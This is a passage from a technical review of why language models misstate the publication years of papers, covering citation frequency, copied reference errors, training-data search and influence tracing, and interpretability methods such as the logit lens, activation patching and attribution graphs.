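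They then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers, with up to 100 papers from each combination of eight disciplines and 13 citation levels. They combined the names from the true list and the model's list and calculated the share that did not appear in both. This error rate was above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for the most cited.

The pattern held for all three models and all eight disciplines, which makes this by far the strongest evidence that frequency matters. But the models were given the paper's year and asked only for names. Names are almost impossible to guess, while a guessed year is often right, so year accuracy should fall less steeply as papers become more obscure. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, accuracy on the year was only about ten points lower for little-cited papers than for popular ones, which fits that expectation,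 although their models could search the web.

Frequent citation can also make a wrong date more likely. Papers that cite He's work on residual learning give the year as 2015 or 2016, depending on the version, so more citations mean more examples of both years. A model that mixes up the versions of a famous paper may have seen each date thousands of times.

### GPT-4.1 and the year 2023

The only studies covered here that directly compare a paper's citation count with how accurately a model recalls its year are small. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked the 100 references by hand in Google Scholar. Fifteen were entirely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had errors, and 17 were invented.

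Niimi scored these 2, 1 and 0 and split the references at the median of 818 citations. The more cited group averaged 1.245 and the less cited group 0.725. The comparison is partly circular, because an invented paper has no citations and presumably fell into the less cited group. The averages imply that this group had 51 references and the other had 49. If all 17 invented papers were among the 51, the 34 real papers there averaged 1.09, which narrows the gap from 0.52 to 0.16.

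A second analysis left out the invented papers. For 81 references, Niimi used a language model to score how similar the generated text was to the true record. The scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count, and references to papers with more than about 1,000 citations matched the true record nearly word for word. The similarity score is a poor guide to dates, though. A reference to an article on generative adversarial networks scored 0.914 out of 1 even though its year, volume, issue and pages were wrong and part of its title was invented.

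For years, the important result is in a longer paper on the same 100 references, Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*. Niimi took the 68 partly wrong references and correlated the accuracy of each field with the citation count:

| Field | Correlation with citation count |
|---|---|
| Title | 0.602 |
| Co-authors | 0.567 |
| First author | 0.504 |
| Journal | 0.373 |
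| Pages | 0.305 |
| Volume | 0.252 |
| Year | 0.038 |

Niimi calls this a hierarchy, in which models learn titles and first authors early because people mention them everywhere, and venues and page numbers late because these appear only in reference lists. On this account, GPT-4.1 hardly ever recalls a year as part of a paper's record and instead estimates when research on the topic was most active.

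That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because the prompt suggested a year. It asked for "recent" papers and included a template with the year 2023. Niimi prints four of the faulty references next to the true records. GPT-4.1 dated all four 2023, while the true years are 2020, 2020, 2021 and 2022. The model didn't always write 2023, since another partly wrong reference has the correct year, 2022. But in the other four it may have followed the template or the word "recent" without estimating anything from the topic.

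The other details in those references support this reading. In one, GPT-4.1 gave volume 66 of *Communications of the ACM* for an article in volume 63. Volume 63 is from 2020 and the journal publishes one volume a year, so volume 66 is from 2023. In another, it gave volume 36 of the NeurIPS proceedings, whose 2020 volume is 33. The template put the year before the title, journal and volume, so the model probably generated 2023 and then details to match. This may also be why Rao and Callison-Burch seldom found references in which only the year was wrong.

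The correlation of 0.038 is also imprecise. With 68 references, it is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.20 and 0.27, and the upper end of that range is higher than the figure for volume numbers. Niimi also left out the 15 references that were entirely correct, including the year, most of which probably cited famous papers. And a correlation near zero doesn't show how often the years were correct, since it would also appear if almost all of them were. In an earlier paper, Niimi describes the year as one of the fields that GPT-4.1 tended to reproduce exactly.

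A better experiment would give the model each paper's title and authors, with no year in the prompt, and ask only for the year. It would cover thousands of papers at each citation level. Zhong and colleagues' sample would suit it well, since they already have the dates.

### When the data contain the error

Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors. OpenAI's preprint of the same work acknowledges that real training data contain many, that models repeat some of them, and that real error rates may therefore be higher than the theorem's minimum.

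Such errors can easily spread through reference lists because researchers copy references from one another. Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark of 13 models is described above, also examined 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer-security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references whose titles it couldn't match. After a month of checking by hand, the team confirmed that 739 were faulty. Of these, 136 gave wrong details for real works, and the team couldn't trace the other 603 to any work.

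Sixteen papers cited AugMix, a method for training image classifiers, under the same wrong title, "A Simple Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty under Data Shift". The real title is "A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty". Google Scholar listed 220 citations of the wrong version. Xu and colleagues found that OpenReview, the website where the conference hosts its papers, gave the wrong title in its ready-made citation, and they think this is the likely source. Seven other papers shared a faulty reference to a work on game theory, and in one case the team traced an error from a prominent paper into later ones that copied it.

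In their survey of researchers, 41.5% of the 94 people with usable answers said they copy reference entries without checking them. Most respondents relied on Google Scholar's citation button, so a mistake in a Google Scholar record can be copied into hundreds of papers.

Wrong years probably spread in the same way, but this study compared only titles, so it couldn't have detected this. Wrong years may even spread more easily than wrong titles, since a reader can still find the paper despite the wrong year.

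A model that learns from conflicting references should, in theory, reproduce their proportions. If 20 training texts date a paper to 2016 and three to 2017, and nothing else in the text helps to predict the year, the training penalty is lowest when the model gives 2017 a probability of 3/23. It would then print 2017 at most about 13% of the time. A few misprints therefore can't explain why a model consistently gives the wrong year for a well-known paper. They could explain it for an obscure paper that the data mention three times, twice with the wrong date, or for a paper whose official citation entry is wrong.

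Comparing several models can suggest whether a wrong date was learned from the training data or guessed. OpenAI's preprint reports what three models answered, without web search, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's 2001 dissertation. GPT-4o dated it to 2002, DeepSeek to 2005 and Llama to 2007, and each gave a different wrong title. If the models had learned a common misprint, they would probably have agreed. Their different dates, all within six years of the correct one, look like guesses.

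### Searching the training text

A researcher can check whether a particular misprint was in the training data by searching for it, if the data are public. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, a tool that compares a model's answer with all of it, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. They sorted every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it, so the software can look up a phrase without reading all of the data. Checking an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average.

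The tool finds the longest passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and keeps the most distinctive ones. For each passage, it displays up to ten documents, ranked by how many words they share with the conversation. In one of the team's examples, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the tool displayed web pages with the same words.

The tool's standard settings are poorly suited to tracing a wrong date in a reference. A matching passage can't cross a line break, and BibTeX puts each field on its own line, so the tool would match the title and the year separately. It also keeps only one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer and favours rare words. For a 60-token reference, it would keep three passages, most likely parts of the title and the author list, and drop a common string like "2017". The user would learn that the paper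 appears in the data but not which year those documents give.

A direct query to the underlying search engine would work better. Zhong and colleagues combined a title with an author's name, and a researcher could combine the title with each candidate year and compare the counts. A person would still need to read the results, because a document that cites the paper usually lists other references with their own years.

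A search for exact words also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens but fell far behind a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match, leaving short fragments that appear in many files. References have the same problem to a lesser degree. "He, K." and "Kaiming He" are the same author, and a text may give a paper's date only as "the following year".

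Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of the model's answer. Even if a search finds a document with the same misprinted year, the model might have guessed that year without it.

### Estimating which texts shaped the answer

The direct way to find a cause would be to delete a document, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. This is too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically. For any text, they can calculate how each weight in the network would have to change to make that text more likely. This set of changes is the gradient. If a training passage and the model's answer have similar gradients, training on the passage probably pushed the model towards the answer.

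Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, traced facts to training passages for a model with 8 billion weights, using its whole corpus of 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, compressed the gradient of each of the 365 million passages to 65,536 numbers, and the resulting index still took up 87 terabytes. For 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, they compared the passages TrackStar retrieved with those retrieved by two ordinary text-search methods.

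They scored the methods in two ways. The first column below shows how high each method ranked a passage that states the fact, where 1 means that such a passage always came first. For the second column, they gave the finished model one more training step on a chosen passage and measured the average change in the probability of the right answer.

| Method | Ranks passages by | Finding passages that state the fact | Change in the answer's probability |
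|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | Similar meaning | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | Similar gradients | 0.338 | +2.11% |

The passages that state a fact often did not have the most effect on the answer. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those that the dataset marks as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

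Part of the explanation is that a model can favour an answer without having seen the fact stated. Many influential passages mentioned only the answer, or only part of a name. When the model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model had probably linked an Ethiopian name to Ethiopia's capital. For a publication year, the equivalent might be another paper by the same first author, or a long page from the journal that repeats "2017" many times.

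Some of the gap also comes from the measure. If the model learned a fact early in training, training on it once more at the end changes little, so a passage can be the original source of an answer and still get a low score. The test is also a training step, which favours a method that selects passages by their gradients. The gap narrowed as models grew. The influential passages of larger models, and of models later in training, more often stated the fact.

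Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 questions on which the model's answer was marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, but many of these answers were acceptable. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset expected "comedian", and it placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom, which does have a Victoria Park, where the dataset expected Australia. Most of the influential passages matched the question only in part, and the researchers conclude that the model was often guessing from partial information.

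This is the best available evidence that wrong answers come from guesses more often than from false statements in the data. It isn't conclusive, because TrackStar may have missed some false statements. When the model answered correctly, TrackStar placed a passage stating the fact in its top ten only 51.5% of the time. The model was also weak by current standards, with 32.4% of answers correct on the full set of facts, and none of the paper's examples concerns a publication date.

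*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that the distinctive value of tracing methods is explanation, and that researchers should judge them by whether they help developers decide what to train on. Wrong dates would make a good test. A developer could correct the dates in the passages a method picks out, train a small model on the corrected text, and see whether it gives more accurate dates.

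### What outsiders can do

Both kinds of tool need the complete training data, and TrackStar also needs the model's weights. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model that Chen and colleagues studied, comes with its weights but not its pretraining text. Outsiders have neither the weights nor the training data for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The companies could run these searches on their own models, and Liu and colleagues point out that their software would work for any developer with access to its own training data.

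An outsider who gets a wrong date from a closed model can still ask OLMo the same question. If OLMo gives the same wrong year, and a document in its training data has that misprint, the closed model may well have learned the error from a copy of the same page, since developers collect much of the same public web. If OLMo's data mention the paper many times, always with the right year, the closed model is less likely to have copied an error or to have seen the date too rarely to learn it. The remaining possibility is that the closed model had stored the right year but failed to produce it, which a researcher can investigate without seeing any training data.

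## Testing whether the model held the right date

When a model gives 2017 for a paper from 2018, its weights may contain nothing about the paper's date, or it may have stored the right date and still scored 2017 higher. The citation looks the same either way, but a missing date needs more training text, while the model may give a stored one if it gets a different prompt or more computation. Researchers tell the two cases apart by trying to get the right date from the same model in other ways, and then by reading its internal values.

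### Stored facts that don't come out

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to measure the difference without access to a model's weights. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and write ten questions about each.

Two of the questions test whether a model has encoded the fact, meaning that its weights contain it. One gives the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer begins, typically about 100 words, for it to continue. The other gives the same passage followed by a question. The model passes if it gets more than half of its eight responses right on either task. Four more questions test whether it knows the fact, meaning that it can produce it without the passage. Two ask directly in different wordings, such as where Oasis played its first gig, and two ask in reverse, such as which band played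 its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model must get more than half of its responses right on each of the four. The remaining questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to produce between a quarter and a third of them when they answered without writing out any reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that the model had encoded but couldn't produce directly, but at most 20% of the facts that it hadn't encoded.

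The gap between encoding and knowing comes partly from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. A model that passed each question 90% of the time, with independent failures, would count as knowing only 66% of the facts. The definitions don't so easily explain the effect of popularity, since they are the same for popular and obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and could directly produce 63.3% of those it had encoded. For the most-read fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. A model could therefore have the date of a little-cited paper in its weights and still have difficulty producing it.

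The 95% figure may not hold for publication dates, because Wikipedia is among the best-covered sources in training data, while much of the research literature may hardly appear there. The encoding test would also need changes for years. A researcher could give the model a reference in a style that puts the year last and let it write the year, but a correct year might be a guess. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that a reader could guess from the passage. If a model has never seen a paper's date but gives the right year a probability of 40% because of the paper's topic, it would get more than half of eight responses right about 17% of the time, and would pass at least one of two such tasks about 32% of the time.

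### Asking the same question again

Resampling is the easiest test and works on any model, including closed ones. The user asks the same question many times with random sampling on and counts how often each answer appears. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) argues that when a model always picks its most likely token and gets a fact wrong, the right answer may still have a small probability. In its experiments, reinforcement learning rewarded models for their own rare correct answers, and the models then gave those answers reliably without learning any new facts.

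Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested resampling on trivia and search-engine questions. Taking the most common of 16 sampled answers raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 50.0% to 51.6%. They then let the model reason before each answer and counted a question as solved if any of the 16 attempts was right. By that count, reasoning and resampling solved 59% of the questions that the model had got wrong, and 47% of those that the larger Llama 3.1 70B had got wrong. The right answer was often among the samples, but a user without the answer key couldn't have picked it out.

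The same criterion would be almost useless for a publication year. In the worked example from the opening section, the model gives the right year, 2018, a probability of 35%, so at least one of 16 samples would almost certainly be right. But a model with no information about the paper, choosing at random among ten years that include the right one, would also have an 81% chance of producing it at least once in 16 samples.

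A fairer test would also ask the model for the years of several invented papers on the same topic, attributed to the same journal. If the model answers 2018 for the real paper in 35% of samples and for the invented ones in 12%, it probably has some information about the real paper's date. If the figures are the same, the 35% comes from the topic and the journal. None of the studies described here ran this comparison.

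### Rewording the question and offering choices

If a fact is in the weights, a different wording might bring it out. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's wording with casual versions of the same questions. In 104 statistical tests across the 13 models, they found no significant effect of wording.

This result concerns average performance, and wording can still determine whether a model answers a particular question correctly. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, which shares its main title with Sok and colleagues' paper, tried four prompt formats on the same questions, changing only the layout and the instruction line. Each model answered between 18 and 45 of 500 questions correctly in one format and incorrectly in another. Getting a different year after rewording a request is therefore informative, but rewording won't correct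 most wrong answers.

Reversing the question made more difference. GPT-5 could directly produce 82.9% of the encoded facts when the question ran in the same order as the Wikipedia text and 74% when it ran in reverse. The disadvantage disappeared in the multiple-choice versions, where nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on those in the original order, so the models could recognise answers that they failed to produce.

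References may create the same difficulty, because citation styles order the fields differently. APA style puts the year before the title, so a model that has seen a paper mostly in APA references has learned to write the title after the year. Asking for the year of a given title reverses that order, but matches the order in styles that put the year last. Nobody seems to have tested whether models date papers better in one style than the other, although the experiment would need only a list of papers and two prompts.

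A multiple-choice test would need closely spaced years, such as 2016 to 2019, or the topic alone would rule out the wrong ones. But Kim and Kang found that models are poor at judging supplied answers, so a wrong choice wouldn't prove that the model lacked the date.

### Supplying the first token of the answer

The next test requires control over how the model's reply begins, which open models allow. Sok and colleagues started each reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model finish it. They tested 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 270 million to 72 billion weights. They excluded single-token answers, because the first token would be the whole answer, and had a language model grade the rest.

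| Model | Wrong answers that the cue corrected | Right answers that the cue spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 21.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 44.5% | 4.8% |

Except in the three weakest models, the cue corrected between 40% and 50% of the errors, whatever the model's size. The cue worked best when the model had nearly chosen the right token without it. It corrected an average of 65.5% of the errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, and 30.3% when the token had ranked below 1,000th.

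A cue can also help someone guess a fact they don't know. For example, anyone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris. Sok and colleagues ran several controls to find out how much this explains. A random first token lowered accuracy in all 16 models, by 22.7 points on average. A plausible but wrong first token, which narrows the options as much as the right one, lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points in the two Llama models they tested.

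In their most careful control, they paired questions that had the same type of answer and whose answers began with tokens the model had rated about equally likely. The model continued an answer to each question twice, once from the first token of the right answer and once from the first token of its partner's answer. For a question about an Olympic host city, the answer might start with "P" for Paris and then with "L" for London. If the cue only narrowed the options, models should continue both starts with the same certainty. Across four models, they continued the right start with more certainty on 60% to 67% of the questions, where chance would give 50%. This is evidence that models hold some facts that they don't produce, but a preference of that size is also compatible with a good deal of guessing.

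Llama 3.1 8B could rarely use this ability to correct itself. Sok and colleagues had it complete an answer from each of 36 first characters, then pick the completion it rated most probable. The right answer was among the 36 for 64.2% of the questions, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.2%, because the model usually gave its original wrong start a higher probability.

The first token is nearly useless as a cue for a publication year. When Llama 3 prints 2017 instead of 2018, its first token, "201", is already right. For Qwen and Gemma, the first token is a "2", which every recent year shares. Among the errors Sok and colleagues studied, 7.4% already began with the right token, and the cue corrected only 5.5% of those. Most wrong years would belong to this group. The cue could help when the error crosses a decade, as when a model that splits years as Llama 3 does gives 2009 for 2010, but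 "201" would then rule out 2009 whether or not the model held the right date. Supplying the last digit would help every time, but it wouldn't show that the model held the date, because it completes the answer.

### Reading the answer before the last layer

The remaining tests look inside the model. A model normally converts the residual stream into logits only after the last layer. The logit lens does this earlier, for example after layer 20 of 32, by applying the model's own final rescaling and output vectors to the stream at that point. This gives a logit for every token, as if the network had ended there. If the correct year is 2018, and "8" scores highest after "201" at layer 20 but "7" scores highest after the last layer, the network had evidence for the correct year that later layers did not carry through to the output.

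The logit lens can be misleading because the middle layers don't necessarily represent a token the way the last layer does. An improved version, the tuned lens, learns a separate translation from each layer into the final layer's format. Researchers can also train a probe, a small classifier, to pick the right token from the stream. Ruscio and Thompson used all three methods on eight open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 8 billion weights. They tested each model on 500 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works.

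They examined the cases in which the model's highest-scoring first token was wrong. They counted a case as readable if, in the middle layers, the right token scored higher than all of the wrong answers, up to eight, to the same type of question. Since a random score would beat eight wrong answers one time in nine, they also trained a probe on random labels as a control.

| Method | Share of failures with a readable right answer, by model |
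|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Tuned lens | 33.3% to 42.5% |
| Trained probe | 27.2% to 30.8% |
| All three methods agree | 9.8% to 16.0% |
| Probe trained on random labels | 10.0% to 14.9% |

The trained probe beat its control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model, so the right date was detectable in more failures than expected by chance. But the methods often disagreed about which failures these were, so a claim that the right date was detectable in a particular failure would depend heavily on the method used.

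### The selection margin

Ruscio and Thompson measure how close the model came to the right answer by the selection margin, which is the logit of the right token minus the logit of its strongest rival:

margin = z(right) − z(strongest rival)

A positive margin means the model selects the right token, and a negative one means it selects another. The margin is calculated for the first token of the answer, which would usually be the wrong token to check when the answer is a year.

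In this example, the model dates the 2018 paper to 2017, and its tokeniser splits the year into two tokens. The logits are again invented.

| Position | Right token | Strongest rival | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "201", logit 8.0 | "200", logit 4.0 | +4.0 |
| Last token | "8", logit 2.5 | "7", logit 3.0 | −0.5 |

The margin of +4.0 would be the same if the model were about to print 2018, because 2017 and 2018 both begin with "201". The error appears only at the last token. With Qwen, the first three digits would have positive margins and the fourth a negative one. With OLMo's two-digit tokens, the comparison at the last token would be between "18" and "17". In general, the margin should be read at the first token where the right and wrong years differ, which is the last token for two years from the same decade.

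Splitting the year complicates the measurement, but there is little reason to think it causes the error. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* found that heavier splitting of dates hurt accuracy in languages with little training text and had a much weaker effect in English, German and Chinese. Bhatia and colleagues' own results include a counterexample. Qwen's tokeniser breaks up dates more than Llama 3's does, but Qwen2.5 7B averaged 57.1% on their three date tasks, compared with 50.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

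The margin also divides into two parts, the right token's lead in the model's average state over many questions and the amount the particular question adds. Suppose the right year is 2018, but after "201" the model on average scores "7" higher than "8" by 0.8, perhaps because its training data contain more references from 2017. If the details of this paper favour "8" by 0.3, the margin is −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5. The model has some evidence for the right year, but too little to outweigh its average preference for "7".

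Ruscio and Thompson found such a leaning towards the wrong token in 67% to 82% of the failures, and the favoured tokens tended to be common. But word frequency alone explained little, because when they removed the direction associated with it from the model's final state, the right token won in only 1.7% to 5.4% of the failures.

### What the edits recovered

Ruscio and Thompson then tried to correct the failures by changing the final state. For each one, they raised the support for the right token to the median level in the model's correct answers. The right token then won in 83.0% to 92.2% of the failures, depending on the model. A random change of the same size worked in at most 0.6%, and changing the rival's support to its typical level in correct answers worked in 2.6% to 7.6%. On five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, raising the right token's support corrected 47.0% to 85.4%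 of the failures.

These figures don't show that the models held the answers. The researchers had to know the right token to raise its score, and the same edit aimed at 1995 would probably make a model print 1995. The edit also worked on answers that no method could read in the middle layers. Ruscio and Thompson used the logit lens to compare readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, and the readable ones recovered less often in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points. The edits do show that weak support for the right token is enough to account for most of these errors at the final step, but they don't explain why the support was weak.

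The failures that the edit couldn't fix have a geometric explanation that may apply to years. The output vectors of two tokens can point in similar directions, so pushing the state towards one token also raises the logit of the other. Suppose the vectors for "7" and "8" have equal length and overlap by 0.6. An edit that raises the logit of "8" by 1.0, from 2.5 to 3.5, also raises that of "7" by 0.6, from 3.0 to 3.6, and the model still prints 2017. The logit of "8" would have to rise by more than 1.25 to change the year. Ruscio and Thompson calculated in advance whether the original rival would stay ahead, and whenever they predicted that it would, the edit failed.

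When the researchers applied the edit while the model was writing, the edit corrected the first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of the failures but the whole answer in only 30.5% to 38.0%. The edit changes only one step, and the unedited model writes the rest. If the right answer is Leonard Cohen and the edit produces "Leon", the model may well continue to Leonardo da Vinci.

Sok and colleagues did something close to this by supplying the token directly, and their results were similar. For Llama 3.1 8B, the cue corrected 46.3% of the errors and the edit corrected 38.0%, though the two tests used different questions and prompts.

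A year that is wrong only in its last digit avoids this problem, because no other digits of the year follow the wrong one. The edit could still affect the rest of the reference. If the year comes before the journal volume, changing it might change the volume too, since GPT-4.1 gave volumes that fitted its wrong year in Niimi's examples.

Ruscio and Thompson also tested questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. They copied the residual stream from the successful run into the failing one, three quarters of the way through the network, and then ran the remaining layers. This produced the right first token in 55.6% to 88.9% of cases, compared with 0% to 12.0% when the copied values came from a different question. The successful format had evidently led the network to build up support for that particular answer before the last quarter of its layers.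 This test would be better evidence than the edits that a model held the right year, because it relies on the model's own correct run, but it only works if some wording produces the right year.

### A correction to the earlier version

Ruscio and Thompson's figures replace those in an earlier version of the paper, which misread the final layer. The software library they used returns the final state after the model's last rescaling step, and their code rescaled it again. The top token computed from this doubly rescaled state matched the model's own top choice in only 16% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. The corrected code reproduces that choice in 96% to 100% of cases.

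The earlier version, which contained the error, reported that raising the right token's support almost never changed the outcome in Qwen2.5 3B, and divided models into two types partly for that reason. The corrected result is that it changed the outcome 90.7% of the time in that model, and Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn the division. They also changed the prompts and the set of failures, so they can't attribute the whole difference to the rescaling. Some smaller comparisons in the new version, including the one between readable and unreadable failures, remain provisional for the eight main models because the code matched records by question text and a few questions occur twice.

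Anyone who reads a margin from a model's internal values should first check that the same code reproduces the year the model printed.

### Dates are a small part of the evidence

Of the 13,635 questions that Sok and colleagues sorted by answer type, only 937 asked for a date, and there is no sign that any of these concerned publications. In their paired test on Llama 3.1 8B, dates gave the weakest result of all types. The model's certainty was higher for the right start in 64.2% of date pairs, compared with 80.9% for creative works. Models may hold dates less firmly than other facts, but the first token of a date also reveals less, which would lower the result too. The grading model also made mistakes on dates. In a sample of 200 answers from a multilingual question set, it disagreed with the researchers 14 times, five of them because it rejected a correct bare year, such as "1776" where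 the answer key had 4 July 1776.

Ruscio and Thompson's results also do not cover years, and their largest model has 14 billion weights. Calderon and colleagues include date answers, but their headline figures combine all answer types.

Researchers could adapt the selection margin to fill this gap. They would collect papers that an open model dates wrongly and measure the margin at the digit where the right and wrong years differ. They would then estimate the model's general leaning from invented papers in the same journals and subtract it from the margin. If the remainder favours the right year but the leaning outweighs it, the model held some evidence of the date. If the remainder favours no year, the date was probably missing.

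## Tracing one wrong date through the network

Tests on hundreds of questions can estimate how often a model holds a fact that it fails to produce. To explain a single wrong year, a researcher has to find which parts of the network put the wrong digit ahead of the right one for that prompt. The researcher chooses the exact prompt and token to study, finds a similar prompt that gives the right year, and copies internal values between the two runs. The next steps are to draw a graph of the computation and test each claimed cause by changing it.

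These steps use a single example, in which the paper, the model's behaviour and all the numbers are invented. In 2017, an author named Moreau published a paper on forecasting river levels. A user asks an open model for the reference to "Moreau's recent paper on river forecasting", and the model begins "Moreau, L. (2018)".

### Fixing the prompt and the token

The researcher saves everything the model had processed when it wrote the wrong digit, including any hidden instructions, the user's request, and the reference as far as "Moreau, L. (201". The researcher then sets the software to always take the most likely token, so that every run gives the same result. If the model now prints the correct 2017, the original error came partly from the random draw. Suppose it prints 2018 again, because after "201" the token "8" has a logit of 4.0 and "7" has a logit of 2.8. The researcher then has to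 explain the gap of 1.2.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose such tokens by strict rules. They collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, coding, mathematics and multi-step tasks with tools. In each, they looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative token from which the model would have reached a correct answer. They also required the two tokens' logits to differ by more than 1, because rounding can shift logits by about 0.5. Only 17% to 41% of the failures qualified, depending on the test, or about 196 in all.

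Wrong years should qualify more often, because the bibliographic record supplies the alternative token. But the rule about the earliest error also applies to references. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, a reference that failed on the year usually failed on the venue too. If the model writes the wrong journal before it reaches the year, the researcher should trace the journal, since the wrong year may follow from it.

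### Finding a prompt that gives the right year

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used two prompts for the swap of Texas and California features described earlier. The prompts differed only in the city they mentioned, Dallas in the first and Oakland in the second, so the researchers could pick out the California features from the second and insert them into the first.

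To trace a wrong date, it is better to keep the same paper and change the wording of the prompt, because two papers differ in everything the model has learned about them. The researcher tries other phrasings until one produces 2017. In the illustration, replacing "recent" with "short" is enough, and moves the gap between "8" and "7" from +1.2 to −0.9. Both words are single tokens, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. There is some reason to suspect that "recent" matters, since GPT-4.1 dated several older papers to 2023 when Niimi asked for recent ones.

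Sometimes no such prompt exists, because the model gives 2018 however the user asks. Tan and colleagues note that suitable pairs of prompts are hard to construct for real failures, and their method needs only the failing prompt. It takes the difference between the model's scores for the wrong and right tokens and divides it up backwards through the layers, by fixed rules, until every word of the prompt has a share. Words with a positive share supported the wrong token. In three of their four tests, these shares were enough to explain most of the failures they analysed, and the usual fault was that the model gave too little weight to relevant words. Masking about two of the tokens with the highest shares was typically enough to change the prediction.

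The method did much worse on mathematics, where it left many errors unexplained. In one, Qwen3 0.6B was calculating 1.0175 to the power of 20 (about 1.41) and, after "1.4", ranked "0" above "1". Tan and colleagues think explaining this would require tracing individual neurons. A wrong last digit in a year is more like that failure than like an ignored instruction.

### Copying values between the two runs

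With two matching prompts, the researcher can use activation patching. The model processes the prompt with "short", which gives 2017, and the software stores the residual stream at every layer and position. The model then processes the prompt with "recent", but at one chosen layer and position the software overwrites the stream with the stored values. The remaining layers run normally, and the researcher reads off the new gap. The result is easier to compare as a share of the difference between the two runs:

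share restored = (gap in wrong run − gap after patching) / (gap in wrong run − gap in right run)

For a model with 32 layers, the invented results might look like this:

| Position of the copied values | After layer | Gap between "8" and "7" | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +1.2 | 0% |
| The changed word | 4 | −0.7 | 90% |
| The last token, "201" | 4 | +1.2 | 0% |
| The changed word | 24 | +1.0 | 10% |
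| The last token, "201" | 24 | −0.6 | 86% |

Early in the network, the influence of "recent" is still at the word's own position. By layer 24 it has moved to the last position, where the model predicts the digit. Attention must have moved it somewhere between those layers, and patching every layer would show which ones were involved.

The researcher should also copy the same values in the other direction, from the run that gave the wrong date into the run that gave the right one, to see whether they are enough to produce the error. Values from an unrelated prompt serve as a control, as they did in Ruscio and Thompson's patching test. A patch at the last position after the final layer is uninformative because it copies the finished answer.

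Patching can only reveal what differs between the two runs, so it can't show what made "7" and "8" the leading candidates in both. The table shows where the influence travels, but not what the copied numbers represent.

### Building an attribution graph

To find out what the numbers represent, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that led to one output token. They consider the model's own neurons poor building blocks for the graph because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons using more interpretable units called features. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, and in the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at a typical token.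 Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the stream at that layer and all later ones. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.

Substituting the features for the neurons gives a replacement model, which is only a rough copy of the original. The best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, though the test left out easy tokens, which the original predicted with a probability of 80% or more.

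To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. At each layer and position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the neurons' real output and the features' approximation of it. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original run. The corrected copy reproduces the original model's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for that one input, because the error terms are computed from it.

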